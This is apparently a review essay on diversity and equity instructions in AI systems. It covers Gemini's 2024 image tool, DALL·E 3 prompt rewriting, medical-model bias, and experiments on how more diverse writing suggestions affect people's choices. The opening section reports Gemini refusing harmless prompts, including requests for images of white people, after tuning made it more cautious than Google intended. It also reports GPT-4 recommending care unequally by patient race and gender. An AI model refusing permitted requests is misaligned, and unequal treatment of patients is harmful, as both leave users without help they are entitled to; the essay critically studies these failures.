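The best-known case of a diversity measure going wrong is the image generator that Google added to its Gemini app in early February 2024. Users found that it produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, which Gizmodo (2024) described as historically inaccurate, and that it apparently refused to generate images of white people. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Google had paused the feature by February 22.

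The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the problem in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and probably don't want every football player or dog walker to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range," and the model also became far more cautious than Google intended, so it refused some harmless prompts.

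Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and said it would improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on. Raghavan wrote that the company had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group.

The post doesn't explain what "tuning" meant. Google may have trained the model differently, added hidden instructions to users' prompts, or both. The episode therefore shows that a measure to increase diversity can produce false images, but not that a sentence in a prompt caused these.

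OpenAI's DALL·E 3 displayed its rewritten prompts, so Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, could see more of the process. When they asked for "a group of rich people" in March and April 2024, the model expanded the request to begin "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people." When they asked for "rich people," the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity. The words "a group of" seemed to trigger the addition, whether or not it was useful. Everyone in 20 images of "a successful person" appeared to be a young white man, though variety would have been welcome there.

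### Open and fixed demographics

Raghavan's explanation depends on a distinction between prompts that people of many demographics would fit equally well and prompts where the user's words, history or some other fact determines who should appear. This distinction applies well beyond images. A diversity instruction can improve the output for the first kind of prompt and make it false for the second.

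Requests often leave each person's demographics unspecified even though facts determine the overall mix. Baum and Villasenor give the example of street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, which should resemble those cities' populations. Questions also often omit a person's demographics without inviting the model to supply them. For example, a diagnosis doesn't have to include a race, unlike a picture of someone walking a dog, which has to show a particular person.

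| Request | What determines the demographics | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone walking a dog | Nothing | Vary the person |
| "A white veterinarian with a dog" | The user | Follow the request |
| German soldiers in World War II | History | Follow the historical record |
| A street scene in Tokyo | The city's population | Match the city |
| Many invented patients with one disease | Who gets the disease | Match real patients overall |
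| A diagnosis for a described patient | The description | Add no attributes |

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, tested how diversity prompts affect the accuracy of images of historical groups. They compiled 756 groups of participants in historical events, recorded the participants' races or genders, and had image generators draw them. The table gives DALL·E 3's results for race with two diversity prompts. Accuracy is the share of seven racial categories that the image correctly included or left out. The last column, converted from the researchers' diversity score, shows how many more racial groups an image contained, on average, than the historical group did.

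| Prompt | Accuracy | Extra racial groups per image |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity prompt | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity prompt | 56.4–56.6% | 2.0–2.2 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 62.9–64.8% | 1.5–1.6 |
| With facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6–69.5% | 1.0 |

The diversity prompts lowered the images' accuracy by about eight points, but it was already quite low without them. When a language model first read the relevant Wikipedia passages and added the facts to the prompt, the images became more accurate than they had been without a diversity prompt. A program classified the faces and surely made some errors, but it classified them the same way in every condition. The gender results are less trustworthy because one row of figures is identical for two image generators, which looks like a copying mistake.

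Text models have the same difficulty. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,000 questions about social groups for *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. The correct answer distinguishes between groups for only half of them. Some questions concern facts, such as which religious groups could argue for asylum, and others concern values, such as which of two insults does more harm. The researchers left out prompts such as "The woman worked as..." because nothing in them determines whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it should be.

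They then tested three large models from 2024 with four published debiasing prompts added, which instruct a model to be unbiased or to ignore protected characteristics. The models nearly always became worse at recognizing differences between groups. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither gender was. These prompts call for equal treatment rather than variety, so the result may not apply to diversity instructions. But the error resembles Gemini's, because the models applied a general rule to questions with factual answers.

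Wang and colleagues also tried prompts that encouraged models to notice differences between groups. These prompts helped where the differences mattered, but they also made models distinguish between groups where they shouldn't. The researchers conclude that no single prompt is likely to make a model treat groups differently only when that is appropriate.

### The case for equity prompts

People who favor equity prompts start from evidence that models already treat patients unequally. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 teaching cases and changed only the patient's race or gender. It recommended advanced imaging 9% less often for Black patients than for White ones. In a heart case, it rated a stress test as highly important in 71% of answers for a man and 58% for a woman. A larger experiment by Omar and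 colleagues, summarized in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, covered nine models and 1.7 million answers about emergency patients. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients with identical symptoms.

On this view, a prompt without an equity sentence isn't neutral, because it leaves those disparities in place. Singh, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *Centering health equity in large language model deployment*, point out that companies selling medical chatbots write hidden prompts that affect how equitable the answers are. A good or bad prompt could therefore affect a huge number of patients.

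Leaving information out can also be a fault. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, worked with equity experts and physicians to define six kinds of bias in medical answers. One is omitting structural explanations. For example, an answer might correctly state that people in some group tend to be diagnosed with cancer at a later stage, without mentioning that the group has worse access to testing. By this standard, some of the population statements that the 2026 study counts as injection would improve an answer to a patient's question.

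A multiple-choice exam gives no credit for such context. It also can't show whether an equity sentence reduces unequal treatment, since that would require giving models the same case with different patients, with and without the sentence. The 2026 experiment therefore measured the drawbacks of equity prompts but hardly any of their intended benefits. The paper cites Pfohl and colleagues to support the claim that guidance increasingly recommends such prompts, but their paper is about detecting bias and suggests filters and further training as remedies.

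Some evidence suggests that prompts can help reduce demographic bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, concludes that prompt engineering showed promise. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, the number of significant race and sex differences varied with the prompt, and step-by-step reasoning appeared to reduce them without a significant change in accuracy. Neither result concerns the effect of adding a general sentence about equity to a prompt.

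Zack and colleagues had GPT-4 invent patients with 18 conditions, and by default it exaggerated real differences in who gets them. For example, 97% of its patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in Black people, were Black. Telling GPT-4 to avoid bias made it overrepresent women and Black patients in every disease, regardless of who actually gets it. Telling it to consider each disease's prevalence made little difference.

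### Wording and checks that might keep the benefit

The simplest precaution is to use an equity sentence only when the case includes details that could lead to unequal treatment. The disparities that Zack and colleagues found arose when the case stated the patient's race or gender. If a case doesn't mention race, the sentence can't correct unequal treatment by race, but it can prompt the model to bring race in, which has its own risks. Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked four chatbots how to calculate lung capacity. The answers contained discredited claims about race only when the question was about a Black patient. Leaving race out isn't a complete safeguard, because some chatbots used outdated race-based formulas for kidney function whether or not the question mentioned race.

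Shorter and more specific wording should also help, given the range from 14% to 56%. A prompt could tell the model to give equal care to patients with the same symptoms and to assume nothing that the case doesn't state. This suggestion follows from the pattern of errors, but the 2026 experiment didn't test such an instruction, and a low injection rate would be of little use if the prompt no longer reduced disparities.

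In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest telling a model that invents patients to match the real distribution of cases, or showing it the cases it has already written. The problem remains in models that reason before answering. In 36,000 cases written by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the share of Black patients was typically 44 and 31 percentage points too high, respectively, compared with 15 points for GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 often mentioned in its reasoning that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group but gave no figures. Supplying the actual percentages may therefore work better than the general reminder that failed with GPT-4, much as retrieved facts improved the historical images.

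Another approach is to have the model first judge whether the situation justifies treating groups differently, then answer the question in light of that judgment. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, with the value questions that Wang and colleagues had written. In 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, this method was the best of five at recognizing relevant differences. Merely defining the two principles for the model worked less well in nearly every case.

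That score covers only questions whose answer key calls for a distinction, so it doesn't penalize a model for making distinctions everywhere. The key also reflects contestable values, such as the view that universities should try to employ more Black teachers. With the two steps, the model sometimes made its error in the first step instead, and correcting that judgment didn't always improve the final answer.

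With any of these methods, someone still has to read what the model writes. Singh and colleagues recommend that hospitals train some clinicians to manage their prompts, monitor answers for bias after deployment, and share what they learn about particular prompts with other hospitals. For an equity sentence, a hospital would compare answers with and without it, in cases that state the patient's group and cases that don't, and check the explanations as well as the diagnoses.

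## Do more diverse suggestions change what people write and choose?

People can ignore any options that a diversity instruction adds to a model's answer. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from writing assistants, because the software can record which suggestions a person accepts, edits or rejects.

### Predictive text that goes against stereotypes

In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) studied predictive text, the next words suggested above a phone's keyboard. They recruited people online to write seven short stories each on their phones. After excluding people who didn't finish or failed an attention check, they had 414 participants and 2,865 stories.

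Every story had a fixed opening, such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that," and participants had to add at least 100 characters. A control group of 74 people wrote without suggestions. The other 340 saw up to three suggested words at a time from a small Llama 2 model. A hidden prompt steered the model toward a particular kind of character, such as a male doctor in one story and a female president in the next. Each participant saw both stereotypical and counter-stereotypical suggestions, which made it harder to guess that the experiment was about bias.

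In effect, this was a constrained prompt that asked for only one gender instead of a balance.

The table shows how many stereotypical characters participants wrote for each counter-stereotypical one. The stereotypical character is a man for the detective's partner, the president and the doctor, and a spouse of the other sex for the two weddings.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
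|---|---|---|---|
| President | 14.67 | 34.33 | 2.38 |
| Doctor | 6.33 | 7.56 | 1.23 |
| Detective's partner | 6.44 | 10.29 | 1.37 |
| Joe's spouse | 12.00 | 11.17 | 3.00 |
| Sherry's spouse | 5.67 | 8.25 | 1.44 |

Counter-stereotypical suggestions lowered the ratio in every scenario, but never below 1. Even when the model suggested only female presidents, participants wrote more than twice as many male ones. The remaining imbalance was not statistically significant for doctors or for Sherry's spouse, so those stories may have been close to parity. The drop in the ratio for Joe's spouse was not statistically significant, but only 29 control stories were about Joe.

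Stereotypical suggestions made little difference. People already wrote mostly stereotypical characters without help, so these suggestions mainly matched what they would have written anyway.

### Leaving the gender out

A ratio can fall because people write more women, fewer men, or both. The next table gives the counts, worked out from the published ratios and test statistics, as shares of all stories in each scenario.

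| Character | Suggestions | Man | Woman | Gender unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | None | 59% | 4% | 36% |
| President | Only women | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Doctor | None | 26% | 4% | 70% |
| Doctor | Only women | 25% | 20% | 55% |
| Detective's partner | None | 79% | 12% | 8% |
| Detective's partner | Only women | 53% | 39% | 9% |

The effect differed across the three scenarios. Women replaced men almost one for one as the detective's partner. The share of male doctors hardly changed, and the additional female doctors replaced doctors of unclear gender. The share of male presidents fell by 24 percentage points, but the share of female presidents rose by only 11. Many participants who saw suggestions for a female president apparently wrote about "the president" without specifying a gender.

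The size of the effect is also much less certain than its direction, because small changes in the counts can shift the largest ratios a lot. The control group wrote 44 male presidents and three female ones, so one more female president would have lowered the ratio from 14.67 to 11.

### Which suggestions people accepted

Baumler and Daumé also compared how often participants accepted words that would reveal a character's gender, such as "she" or a first name. Participants accepted words for a male character significantly more often than those for a female one in all three scenarios. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations for the detective's partner, 0.44 for the president and 0.18 for the doctor. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no choice is at most 0.5, so the acceptance rates differed by no more than about 24, 22 and 9 percentage points.

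This wasn't because participants disliked suggestions in general. In the president stories, they relied on the model equally often overall, whichever gender it suggested, but they were selective about the few words that determined who the president was.

Participants could also accept a suggested character's gender but reject the personality. In stories where the model suggested a threatening president, only 8 of the 162 presidents were threatening, about the same rate as across all the president stories. When the suggested president was a threatening woman, participants wrote benevolent female presidents more often than the control group did.

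Beliefs about gender seem to affect how writers respond to suggestions more than their own gender does. After the writing tasks, participants rated how competent their closest friends considered various groups to be. Those who gave women higher ratings than they gave men wrote more female detectives when the model suggested them. The effect for doctors was similar but weaker, and the two groups wrote similar stories without suggestions. Women and men did not differ significantly in how they responded to suggestions. People with only elementary English overrode the fewest suggestions, so a biased keyboard may influence them most.

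### What a balanced keyboard would do

Baumler and Daumé describe their results as an upper bound on what removing bias from predictive text can achieve. Companies are unlikely to release a keyboard that suggests only female presidents, and one that suggested women half the time should have a smaller effect.

To estimate that effect, they interpolated between the results for all-male and all-female suggestions. If half of the writers saw suggestions for a female detective and half for a male one, about 25.5% of the detectives with a clear gender would be women. That is still far from half, but nearly twice the 13% in stories written without suggestions.

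A developer might aim to match the share of women among US detectives, which was 26.3% in 2023. If the keyboard suggested women 26.3% of the time, only about 17.7% of detectives in the finished stories would be female. To reach 26.3% in the stories, it would have to suggest women 52.2% of the time. A developer therefore has to decide whether the target applies to the model's output or to what people write with its help.

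These estimates assume that each writer sees suggestions for only one gender in a given story. A real keyboard could offer "he" and "she" next to each other. Baumler and Daumé suspect, but didn't test, that suggesting "she" would then have even less effect, because a writer who prefers "he" could tap it instead. Their upper bound also applies only to single-word suggestions, and longer ones might change people's writing more.

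### Two candidates for one job

A hiring experiment tested longer suggestions. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) showed 672 people in the United States the résumés of two equally qualified graduates, "Jennifer" and "John", who were applying to be financial analysts. Participants then wrote about 150 words on each candidate without access to the résumés.

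Participants pressed a key to get short phrases from a writing assistant based on GPT-4o, and had to do so at least eight times. The suggestions for John were always neutral. Each participant was randomly assigned to get neutral suggestions for Jennifer, stereotypically feminine ones such as "friendly and approachable," or stereotypically masculine ones such as "confident in financial analysis." Participants could accept, edit or ignore any suggestion.

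The phrases changed the writing. Participants accepted 73% of the suggestions for Jennifer, and these made up 39% of the words in her evaluations. Neither figure differed significantly between the groups, so people didn't noticeably resist the counter-stereotypical phrases. Those phrases increased the share of words about competence by three percentage points and reduced the share about warmth by nearly two points.

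The effects on what participants thought of Jennifer and how they treated her were smaller.

| Suggestions for Jennifer | Would hire Jennifer | Would rather work with Jennifer | Jennifer's salary | John's salary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.5% | 67% | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 |
| Feminine | 39.7% | 71% | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 |
| Masculine | 44.6% | 57% | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 |

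Masculine phrases did not significantly change the hiring decision. A majority in every group chose John, although most participants thought they would enjoy working with Jennifer more. Ratings of Jennifer's technical skill were 0.22 points higher than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale, but the difference fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Her ratings for experience, confidence and leadership did not change reliably.

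More people trusted Jennifer to lead a difficult project after masculine suggestions than after feminine ones (98 versus 75). But the masculine group did not differ reliably from the neutral group on this question, so part of the difference may come from feminine suggestions making her look less like a leader.

### The salary gap

Liu and colleagues conclude that the masculine suggestions eliminated the salary gap. The gap was statistically significant with neutral and feminine suggestions but not with masculine ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because such a difference in significance can arise by chance. The proper test is whether the sizes of the gaps differ significantly from each other.

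The published averages and test results allow a rough version of that test. The gap was $628 smaller with masculine suggestions than with neutral ones, and the standard error of that difference is about $450. If the suggestions had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six.

Jennifer's average offer was also only $314 higher with masculine suggestions. The other half of the narrowing in the gap between their offers came from John, whose average offer was $314 lower even though the suggestions about him were the same. The masculine suggestions may have had a useful effect on pay, but the experiment doesn't establish one.

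### Was it backlash?

The clearest effect on people's opinions was that masculine suggestions made Jennifer less likable. Her warmth rating fell by 0.39 points and her friendliness rating by 0.30. The share of people who would rather work with her than with John fell from 67% to 57%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be gender backlash, in which people penalize a woman for being assertive because they expect women to be warm. They acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. A simpler explanation is that some of the phrases explicitly described Jennifer as unfriendly. The assistant matched the tone of the participant's sentence, so it could complete a criticism with "takes charge too much" or "less attuned to others' needs." Participants could also see their evaluations while they rated the candidates, and someone who had just written that Jennifer is less approachable would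 probably rate her as less friendly.

Giving John the same phrases would help separate these explanations. If they made him seem equally unlikable, the problem would be the phrases rather than a reaction to an assertive woman. It would also help to test only positive phrases about competence, because an employer who wanted to counter a stereotype would have no reason to suggest that a candidate is hard to work with.

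### Career and college recommendations

People choosing for themselves may prefer recommendations that follow gender patterns. Baumler and Daumé summarize experiments by Clarice Wang and colleagues (2022 and 2023) and by Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025) on recommendations of careers and college majors. The experiments compared ordinary systems, which reproduced gender differences, with systems adjusted to remove gender bias. Participants preferred the biased recommendations overall, and Krause and colleagues found this preference stronger among women.

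People may prefer the biased recommendations because they expect careers to match stereotypes, which would fit Richter and colleagues' finding that people usually want images to resemble the gender mix they believe is real. But the biased recommendations may also fit people's existing interests better. A woman who already wants to be a nurse will like a list that includes nursing, whatever she thinks about other women's careers. Removing information about gender can make the list less accurate for her, even if it makes the recommendations more equal across the population.

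A preference for one list also doesn't show what someone would do with the other. A student might like a list less because it contains unfamiliar subjects, but still look into one of them.

People also seem to rely more on a system whose bias matches their own. Zipperling and colleagues (2025), whose work Baumler and Daumé also review, found that people who made more gender-biased decisions on their own relied more on a gender-biased system than on an unbiased one. If this holds for diversity instructions, the people whose choices the more varied answers are meant to change may be the least likely to use them.

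The bias of suggestions does not reliably predict the bias of the final decisions, though. In a 2022 experiment by Peng and colleagues, people matched short biographies to occupations with the help of gender-biased software. With one kind of software, people and machine together were less biased than either was alone, but with a simpler kind the opposite happened.

### Suggestions that make writing more alike

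Suggestions can also reduce variety. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) studied people writing with a model that favored Western culture. According to Baumler and Daumé, Indian participants who used its suggestions described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. These writers presumably knew more about the festivals than the model did, so the suggestions displaced knowledge they already had.

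This differs from the predictive-text experiment, in which people resisted suggestions that contradicted their expectations. A generic sentence about a festival leaves out details without contradicting anything the writer believes, and the writer may not notice the missing details or may not think they are worth adding.

Padmakumar and He (2024) offer some support for the idea that more varied suggestions preserve more variety in what people write. As Baumler and Daumé describe it, their experiment on argumentative essays found that different assistants made people's essays alike to different degrees, depending on how varied the assistants' suggestions were. The result is about how similar the essays were, so it doesn't show whether more groups or cultures appeared in them.

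### Paying people to be original

Another approach is to give the diversity instruction to the person instead of the model. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two experiments in which some participants could earn a bonus for original work and others for good technique. In each experiment, half the participants wrote alone and half could use GPT-5 Mini as they liked. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the second, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera.

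Most people with access to the model asked it for a complete draft, 91% in the story task and 83% in the camera task. The first drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with someone waking up. Participants then edited heavily. On measures of meaning and style, the first drafts were on average 43% more alike than the texts people submitted. But in 19 of 28 comparisons, the final texts of people who used AI were still significantly more alike than those of people who wrote alone.

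In the camera task, AI users offered a bonus for originality wrote pitches that were significantly more varied, on six of seven measures, than those of AI users offered a bonus for technique. In the story task, the differences were mostly in the same direction but not statistically significant, possibly because each group had only 50 people. In both tasks, AI users offered the originality bonus still produced less varied writing than people working alone.

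The difference in the camera task may partly come from the comparison group, whose technique bonus depended on how well the pitch communicated information about the product. This encouraged everyone to repeat the same features, which may have made their pitches more alike, apart from any effect of the originality bonus. But this can't easily explain the whole result, because among people who wrote alone, the same two bonus groups differed significantly on only three of the seven measures.

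The researchers also estimated how much of each final text came from the model by looking for word sequences that first appeared in its answers and not in the participant's request. In the camera task, the median share was 87% for AI users who could earn the technique bonus and 67% for those who could earn the originality bonus. Participants who kept less of the model's text submitted more varied work, but they still used the model. Many asked for a draft, read it and then wrote something else.

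More elaborate prompts seemed to help less. In the story task, people rewarded for originality spent up to 50% more time on their prompts, but their stories did not become comparably more varied. In the camera task, they spent hardly any extra time on prompts but submitted much more varied pitches. Jo and Raghavan infer that most of the gain came from people's own editing. This is plausible, but the study did not randomly assign how much AI text people kept, and those who kept little may already have been more confident writers.

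Participants with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text, and their final work was more alike. Texts written for the originality bonus scored somewhat lower on technical quality.

### When everyone uses the same assistant

Each writer may be satisfied with their own text, so a lack of variety across writers is easy to miss. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) measured how variety across a population changes as more people use the same assistant.

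Participants wrote very short stories or proposed explanations for strange events, such as stars disappearing one by one. In the examples the researchers give, people working alone suggested that an artist was erasing the stars, that a cloud was blocking them, and that aliens were draining their energy. Three separate answers from the model, a large version of Qwen3, all involved dark matter or something like it drifting across the galaxy.

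The researchers define collective diversity as the average difference between two randomly chosen answers. If a share $x$ of the population uses the assistant, there are three kinds of pair. Both people may have worked alone, both may have used the assistant, or there may be one of each. The diversity of the whole population is therefore

$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_{\text{alone}} + x^2 D_{\text{AI}} + 2x(1-x) D_{\text{mixed}}$$

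where each $D$ on the right is the average difference within pairs of that kind.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two people working alone differ by 0.6 on average, two people using the assistant differ by 0.3, and a mixed pair differs by 0.6. If 10% of people use the assistant, the diversity of the population is 0.597, barely below the 0.6 with no users. At 50% it is 0.525, and at 100% it is 0.3. Three-quarters of the loss occurs as the second half of the population adopts the assistant, because pairs of users are rare until it becomes common. With numbers like these, a company that tested an assistant on a tenth of its staff would see almost no loss of diversity across its staff.

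In the experiment, diversity fell fastest when people copied the model's answer. It fell less when people edited the model's draft or the model finished theirs. Copying also took the least effort and produced the answers that human raters scored highest, so a user who wants a good answer quickly has good reason to copy, even though copying reduces collective variety the most.

Nguyen and colleagues found two changes that reduced the loss of variety. One let people and the model exchange ideas at more stages of the work. The other used a mixture of models and personas, so that different users received help from different sources. The second change is the closest of these results to a test of more diverse suggestions, and it made the population's answers more varied. It depends on suggestions differing from user to user, which a plain request for diversity in every user's prompt usually doesn't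 achieve.

### Why the results differ

Suggestions changed what people wrote more easily in some experiments than in others. *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos) found that people wrote more positive restaurant reviews when the suggested phrases were positive. In an essay experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), which Baumler and Daumé review, people were more likely to argue that social media harms society when their assistant favored that view, and less likely when it favored the opposite one. But in another experiment, people wrote more than twice as many male presidents as female ones even when a predictive keyboard suggested only women.

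Baumler and Daumé think stereotypes may be harder to change than opinions about a restaurant or social media. Within their experiment, participants whose friends thought women more competent accepted more female detectives, which supports this. Comparing experiments is less informative because they differed in more than topic.

The suggestions also differed in length. A writer can replace a suggested "she" with "he" in two keystrokes, so they have little reason to accept a character they didn't have in mind. A phrase or paragraph saves more work and can contain several ideas. Dhillon and colleagues (2024) found that paragraph-length suggestions influenced people's opinions more than shorter ones. Length may help explain why participants accepted nearly three-quarters of the phrases about Jennifer, whatever traits the phrases described.

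Paid participants may also accept long suggestions more readily than people writing for themselves, because they want to finish the task. Baumler and Daumé used single-word suggestions partly for this reason. Jo and Raghavan make a similar point about earlier experiments in which people had little reason to stand out. The large effects of long suggestions may therefore be smaller when people care about the result.

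The type of decision may also matter. Liu and colleagues point out that participants could raise Jennifer's salary without lowering John's, but hiring her meant rejecting him. People might give a counter-stereotypical candidate more credit but still choose someone else when they can pick only one. The study's salary result is too uncertain to confirm this, but the distinction matters for lists of experts or products, from which people often choose only one.

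Choosing from such a list also differs from using a keyboard that suggests only women, because a list with five women still has five men on it, and a person who wants a man can pick one with no extra effort. If Baumler and Daumé are right about "he" and "she," a balanced list should change choices less than a one-sided one. But someone looking for an unfamiliar kind of expert may have no one in mind, and can't choose a woman whose name never appears. In that case, adding women to the list could have a large effect.

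None of these experiments compared whom people chose from a list written with a diversity instruction with whom others chose from a list written without one. Such a test would also need to account for the makeup of the lists. Suppose an instruction raises the number of women on a ten-person list from one to five. If people chose at random, the share who picked a woman would rise from 10% to 50%. If it rose only to 25%, the instruction would have changed many choices, but people would still be choosing each man three times as often as each woman.
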